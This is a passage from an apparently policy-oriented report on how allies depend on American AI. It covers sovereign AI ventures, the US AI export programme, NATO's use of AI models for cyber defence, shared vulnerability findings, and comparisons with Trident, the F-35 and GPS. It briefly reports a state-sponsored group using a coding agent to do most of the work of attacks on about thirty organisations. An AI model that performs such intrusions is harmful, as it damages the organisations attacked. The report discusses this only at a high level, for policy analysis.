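| Whose law applies | Local law to the data, American export law to new versions | French and EU law to the data, American export law to Google's software | Emirati law to the site, American law to the operators and chips | Kazakh law to the model, Chinese export law to a new private base |
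| What local staff learn | Running the model and connecting it to their systems | Operating and securing a large cloud | Building, powering and cooling data centres | Further training, probably not pretraining |
| One month after the supplier leaves | Everything works, if the licence allows | Everything works on the last approved version | OpenAI's models stop; G42's own chips can run others | Everything works |
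| One year after | It works, but open models have probably overtaken it | It works, with more and more unrepaired flaws | The same, with no new American chips if Washington ordered the exit | It works but is out of date |

Stargate UAE is the most expensive of the four and loses the most in the first month, but its owners would still have the site and power supply, which take years to build and which another operator could use.

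Suppliers sometimes withdraw before a data centre is built. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, its British data centre project, and has stepped back from another in Norway. By June 2026 its programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, had 18 initiatives. About half involved Stargate data centres, and six dealt only with education. A government that plans around an announced data centre can lose it to a change in the developer's finances as easily as to an American order.

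### The American export programme

The US government now wants to sell complete AI systems abroad, as Chinese companies do. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to promote packages that include chips, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. The department's International Trade Administration (2026) reports that it received 78 applications from groups of companies by the 30 June 2026 deadline.

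In November it chose 33 of these consortia, with 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. It also renamed the scheme the American SI (for "Super Intelligence") Exports Program, as IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports. American diplomats and trade officials will present the packages to foreign buyers as what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a standing "menu". According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the other possible benefits are priority in export licensing and referrals for federal loans.

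Selection for the programme doesn't bring a contract, so by early December the programme had produced a list of sellers. Faster licensing might help a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf, whose chips need a licence anyway, but it would help Germany less. None of the listed benefits includes a promise of continued access, although the June suspension had shown allies why they might want one.

The packages also make it harder for a government to replace its chips, cloud or model separately, because all three come from one American group. A second route, which opened on 30 November, may suit allies better. Companies can form a group for a particular deal and supply only the layers the buyer needs, so a country could order American chips and security software to run its own model.

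Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and worry that it will merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Their worry has some support, since Microsoft and IBM, which are in the programme, have sold to foreign governments for decades. CNAS doubts the larger aim, arguing that no country, not even a close ally, will accept dependence on a complete American system, and that Washington would do better to help partners build their own projects on American technology and to make access more predictable.

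### Skill and leverage, or dependence on another layer

The case for these ventures rests on their lasting benefits to the host country. S3NS has given France a team that can run a large cloud and check its software. Meinhardt and colleagues credit many of the American projects with giving local developers their first real access to AI chips. Chatham House, in its advice to middle powers, presents the Emirates as having used its money, energy and location to become "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The licences partly support that view, since G42 received its own chips a month after the American companies did. But Abu Dhabi's influence didn't exempt it from the licence requirements of November 2026.

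Critics answer that these arrangements only shift the dependence. Nvidia sells governments "AI factories", prebuilt data centres that it can install in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries by June 2026, and such sales reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. A national telecoms company usually runs the machines, so the data stays in the country. But the chips and much of the software still come from one American company, and switching to AMD would mean rewriting a lot of code. Meinhardt and colleagues also expect the Stargate data centres to run only OpenAI's models, which would stop host countries from using them to switch between model suppliers.

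Critics are right that these arrangements move dependence rather than end it, but some forms of dependence give a government more time to find a replacement after a cutoff. Access to a remote model can end within minutes, while S3NS's software would degrade over months and a country's own chips would last for years. The extra time helps only if the country has people who can install a replacement. A venture wastes that time if it trains no such people or forbids other models on its machines.

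Governments have the most influence over these terms before they sign, so Chatham House advises them to get written guarantees of access and conditions for suspending the deal at that stage. They should also keep enough engineers at home to test and connect foreign systems. Leicht adds that a data-centre contract should leave the owner free to change model providers, and notes that most Stargate deals are too small to supply a whole economy. Japan spreads its risk further by renting American clouds, using SoftBank's networks and paying for Japanese-language models for government work. That takes more expertise than buying one package, and Chatham House warns that a country that buys from every side may end up distrusted by all of them.

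## Military and intelligence use

Armed forces can get AI models through the same channels as hospitals and tax offices, but they need much more than the model itself to make it useful. If an intelligence officer wants to use a model to find out which enemy air-defence units moved overnight, it has to run on a classified network with access to the night's reports, and the officer has to know how far to trust the answer.

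### What an armed force needs besides a model

| Need | What a partner can supply | What the armed force has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| A secure network | Chips, servers and disconnected cloud software | Guarded buildings, cleared staff, rules on who may connect |
| Its own operational data | Tools for sorting and searching it, some shared intelligence | Sensor records, field reports, repair logs |
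| Links to existing systems | Connections to the partner's own products | Access to older national systems and people who understand them |
| Testing | General methods and test scenarios | Tests on its own missions, terrain and equipment |
| Trained users | Courses, visiting engineers, joint exercises | Staff time, and commanders who know when to overrule the machine |
| The right to use the model for the task | A licence or an exemption from one | Its own legal review |

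Partners can help least with data. A model fine-tuned on classified reports may repeat them to anyone who can use it, because its weights can't record who is cleared to know what. With retrieval, the search program can check an officer's clearance before passing a document to the model. This gives armed forces a security reason to prefer retrieval, which also costs less. A partner can install the search software without seeing the documents.

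The needs also depend on one another. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile, the jet's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working, and the battery's crew had learned in training to trust the software, so better software alone might not have saved the jet.

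A customer can lose the right to use a product even when the supplier's government does not object to the use. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The US government had not asked for the cut-off, and Israel is one of its closest partners.

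### Llama, Mistral and Maven

Meta bans military use of its Llama models but has made exceptions for the United States and some allies. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, and to those of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. The exceptions only grant permission, so a defence ministry still has to find its own network, data and engineers.

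Meta's exception to its ban on military use may also be narrower for the EU members, because it doesn't clearly lift the Llama 4 licence's bar on users based in the EU. Older text-only models such as Llama 3.1 have no such bar. The ban on military use mainly restrained countries that respect licences, since Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had already built a tool from an early Llama model. The exception also covers an ageing family of models, because Meta has held back its newer Muse Spark model.

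France chose a domestic supplier, the developer Mistral. Its armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement in December 2025 and announced it the following month. The agreement gives all the armed services, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models, software and engineers, running on French infrastructure. No American order can directly end this access, although the infrastructure still depends on foreign chips. However, Mistral's models are weaker than the leading American and Chinese ones.

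Meta's permission allows military use of its models but does not provide a working system, which NATO bought from the American company Palantir. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor feeds and reports on one screen, and uses AI models to help staff find targets and plan operations. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) signed the contract in March 2025, about six months after commanders set out their requirements. The contract was for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs NATO's military operations, and did not equip the 32 members' own forces. If Palantir withdrew, NATO would keep its data but would have to reconnect every feed to another system.

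NCIA also signed a contract with Google Cloud in November 2025 for its disconnected edition, to serve a NATO centre in Poland that studies lessons from the war in Ukraine. Of NATO's two purchases, this one should be less disrupted if the supplier withdraws, because the machines need no outside connection.

### From the Ankara corridors to a NATO account

Access to the strongest AI models was discussed in side conversations when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its June suspension of two Anthropic models. In a preview of the summit that drew on Politico's reporting, Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. Only a few countries, including Britain, had at first been allowed to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, and EU institutions were openly demanding access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could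 have every capability their adversaries have if they moved first. Secretary General Mark Rutte's summary of the results (NATO, 2026) stressed rising defence spending, new capabilities and arms production.

The United States had reason to be careful about sharing such models with allies, because a model provided to protect an ally's networks could also help that ally, or anyone who had infiltrated it, break into American ones. According to Stanciuc, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test, and American agencies were trying it for espionage as well as defence.

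By November NATO had access to comparable models from another supplier. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was providing advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions through NCIA, under a programme called Daybreak. The programme covers authorised work such as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), the EU's cyber agency ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland also have access. Stan's *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

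Some of this work builds skills that would remain useful without OpenAI. From 2 to 6 November, participants in NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn built, deployed and evaluated their own AI agents. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped them. An operator who has learned to set limits on an agent and check its work can do the same with a different model.

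NATO's peak use of 300 billion tokens a month is about 116,000 a second. At the speed in the SGLang guide, about 40 chips running Kimi K3 could handle this for under $1 million a year at a large cloud company's costs. NATO can easily afford that much computing power, so OpenAI's main contribution is a stronger model. If NATO were cut off, its own institutions could therefore keep a substitute service running with a weaker model, though whether that would be good enough depends on the attacker.

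### When an older model is enough

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as searching for weaknesses and stealing passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, including default passwords and systems that nobody had updated.

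An older model can help a great deal against attacks like these. The flaws are already public, so the model has to match them to the organisation's software and put the urgent repairs first. It can also help review logs for signs of an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March 2026 that AI attackers tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, although a full attempt on a simulated company network cost only about £65.

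People are often the bottleneck in fixing software flaws. If a team can repair ten flaws a week and its older model already finds thirty, a model that finds sixty only lengthens the repair queue. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect this is the immediate problem, because AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A stronger model would still help if it could write and test the repairs, but a person has to approve any change to a working radar or power station.

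### When an older model fails

The older model becomes inadequate when the attacker is looking for flaws that nobody has published. The defender then has to find the same flaws first, and near misses are costly. Suppose an attacker's model could find 100 unknown flaws in a country's software, and the defender's older model finds a share d of them, all of which the defender repairs. If the attacker has a chance p of finding and using each remaining flaw within a year, the chance of at least one break-in is

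1 − (1 − p)^(100 × (1 − d))

With p at 5 per cent, a defender that finds 80 per cent of the flaws has a 64 per cent chance of suffering a break-in, while one that finds 95 per cent has a 23 per cent chance. These numbers are illustrative, and real flaws are not independent of one another, but a model that finds 80 per cent of the flaws can still leave a network badly exposed.

The best European evidence leaves this question open. In November ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, published a review in which several AI models checked 27 software projects. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that software maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the AI-flagged issues they assessed. Fox and Lion put the number of potential issues at 88, which makes about 84 genuine ones. The models therefore raised few false alarms,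 which saves staff time. But the confirmation rate doesn't measure how many flaws they missed, and it covers source code, not running systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI does not yet let attackers break into networks with basic security measures in place. That was a fair reading of the known campaigns, but those measures are weak protection against the strongest models. Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and even a fully updated computer contains flaws that its maker doesn't know about.

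Who the attacker is matters more than how far open models generally lag the frontier. Criminals mostly have the same open models as an ally's defenders, whereas a hostile state may have stronger models than anyone can buy. An open model on its own machines is a sensible defence for a local council, whose most likely attacker is a criminal gang. A defence ministry that faces Russia or China needs stronger help, at least some of the time.

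An ally may not need continuous access to a foreign model to secure its military networks. Much of the software on these networks is commercial or open-source, and a ministry can have the model examine the open-source parts over the internet without revealing any secrets. A country that uses remote access early to fix its software keeps those repairs even if the supplier later withdraws. Fighting an intruder already inside a network, however, requires access to the model at that moment and exposes sensitive data to it.

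### Sharing findings in place of models

A government can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unreleased models at the two companies found the weaknesses, and that neither company will publish its methods.

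Britain learned of the discovery, a new threat to encryption, from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms. He left it to the NSA to explain who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. The NCSC saw no immediate threat and kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems.

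Countries that had only the public documents knew much less. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reports that the NSA told administrators to list every algorithm they use and to flag certain elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption keys and digital signatures. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) notes, however, that the agency did not state that the methods on its removal list were broken. The NSA even allowed a larger version of RSA, an old and widely used encryption method, as a stopgap. Claessens' *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026) reports that the European Commission shared the American concern and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines.

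A warning about a security flaw is immediately useful, even to a country with no strong model. The recipient can often check it easily, because testing a proof or a working attack takes far less skill than discovering one. The supplier also keeps control of the model. For flaws in widely used products, shared findings could give allies most of the protection that access to the model would.

Whoever finds a software flaw chooses what to share and when. For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. After hackers stole and published the attack code, criminals and hostile states could use it too. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. The American government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose,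 and its intelligence agencies take part.

Cryptography sharpens the conflict of interest, because an agency that can break an old cipher can read messages it recorded years ago, including allies' messages. There is no evidence that the NSA is using the December discoveries this way, but an ally would have trouble finding out if it were. American findings are also unlikely to cover software that only one ally uses, such as a national railway's signalling system, unless somebody uses a strong model to examine it.

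Intelligence sharing can stop as suddenly as remote access to a model. In March 2025 the United States paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. Ukraine could still use what it had already received, but information about moving targets goes out of date within hours, while a repair to a software flaw remains useful for much longer.

### Trident, the F-35 and GPS

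Allies have depended on American military technology for decades, on terms that left them with very different amounts of independence.

The closest partnership is between the United States and Britain on nuclear missiles. Under a 1963 agreement, extended to Trident in 1982, Britain bought 58 missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. It builds its own submarines and warheads, and only the prime minister can authorise a launch. A submarine at sea needs no American code to fire, and the missile steers by its own instruments and the stars, without GPS. However, the missiles go to an American base in Georgia for servicing. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, estimated that if the United States ended all cooperation, the British force would probably last for months, not years.

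Buyers of the F-35 fighter have only limited independence from the United States. They own the aircraft and can fly missions without asking, and in 2025 the Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that the jet had a "kill switch". But they rely on a shared pool of spare parts, American software updates and mission data files, which help the jet recognise enemy radars. Britain and Australia prepare their files in a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida. Without new files the jet still flies, but it gets worse at recognising threats as opponents change their equipment.

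Turkey gained experience and income from helping to make the F-35, but no aircraft it could use. Washington removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had already paid for some of the jets. President Trump promised again at the Ankara summit to supply the jets, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) judged that the same barriers remained.

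A civilian GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals, so it is useless if the signals stop, unless it can read another system's. The possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make Europe build Galileo, while Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. EU governments approved Galileo in 2002, and its first services began in December 2016. Sharing the system created a new dependence for its members. When Britain left the EU, it lost access to Galileo's encrypted government signal, although it had helped to pay for the system.

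| Technology | What the recipient can do alone | What it needs from the supplier | If the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident | Launch the missiles on board | Missile servicing and parts | The force lasts for months |
| F-35 | Fly with the parts and data in stock | Parts, software, help with threat data | The fleet shrinks and its data goes out of date |
| Civilian GPS | Nothing | A continuous signal | Service stops, unless the receiver also uses Galileo or another system |
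| Closed AI model, remote | Keep the repairs and findings it has already made | Every answer | Service stops at once |
| Open AI model, saved | Run and adapt it | The next version, and usually chips | It keeps working for years but falls behind |

### Where a file differs from a missile

The GPS comparison fits remote access to AI well, since in both cases a foreign state can interrupt a service that its allies use every day. But GPS receivers only pick up a signal, so the United States can't tell who is using it or where, whereas an AI supplier receives every question. A defence ministry that asks a hosted model about a port's weak points reveals its concerns to the supplier, and possibly to the supplier's government, unless the contract and the technology prevent it.

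Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, is a poor guide to what a rival AI project would achieve. Allies have the same motive to duplicate AI, but a copy would lose its value much faster. The standard for a navigation system is fairly stable, so Galileo could arrive late and still match GPS. A frontier model that took 14 years to match the one that prompted it would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

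Model weights are harder to control than Trident missiles because they can be copied. Washington can deliver 58 missiles to Britain and know that Britain can't make more from them, but an ally with an unprotected copy of Mythos could make any number of copies, and a spy who stole one would have the whole capability permanently. Washington also couldn't control the ally through servicing, because a file doesn't wear out. Handing over the weights of a hacking model is therefore a greater risk for Washington than selling missiles to Britain, even though the missiles are far more destructive. Washington would probably insist on encrypted chips or American operators, which would bring back much of the dependence the ally wanted to escape.

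Suppliers also have less control over technology that can be copied. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Open-weight models spread in the same way. Unlike an ally that lost access to the F-35, an ally that lost access to Mythos 5 could download a substitute, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is roughly as good at hacking.

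The F-35's threat library is the closest parallel to a downloaded model. Both keep working without the supplier but become less useful as opponents improve. However, a country with enough engineers can retrain the model on attacks against its own networks, while updates to the F-35's library depend on a laboratory in Florida.
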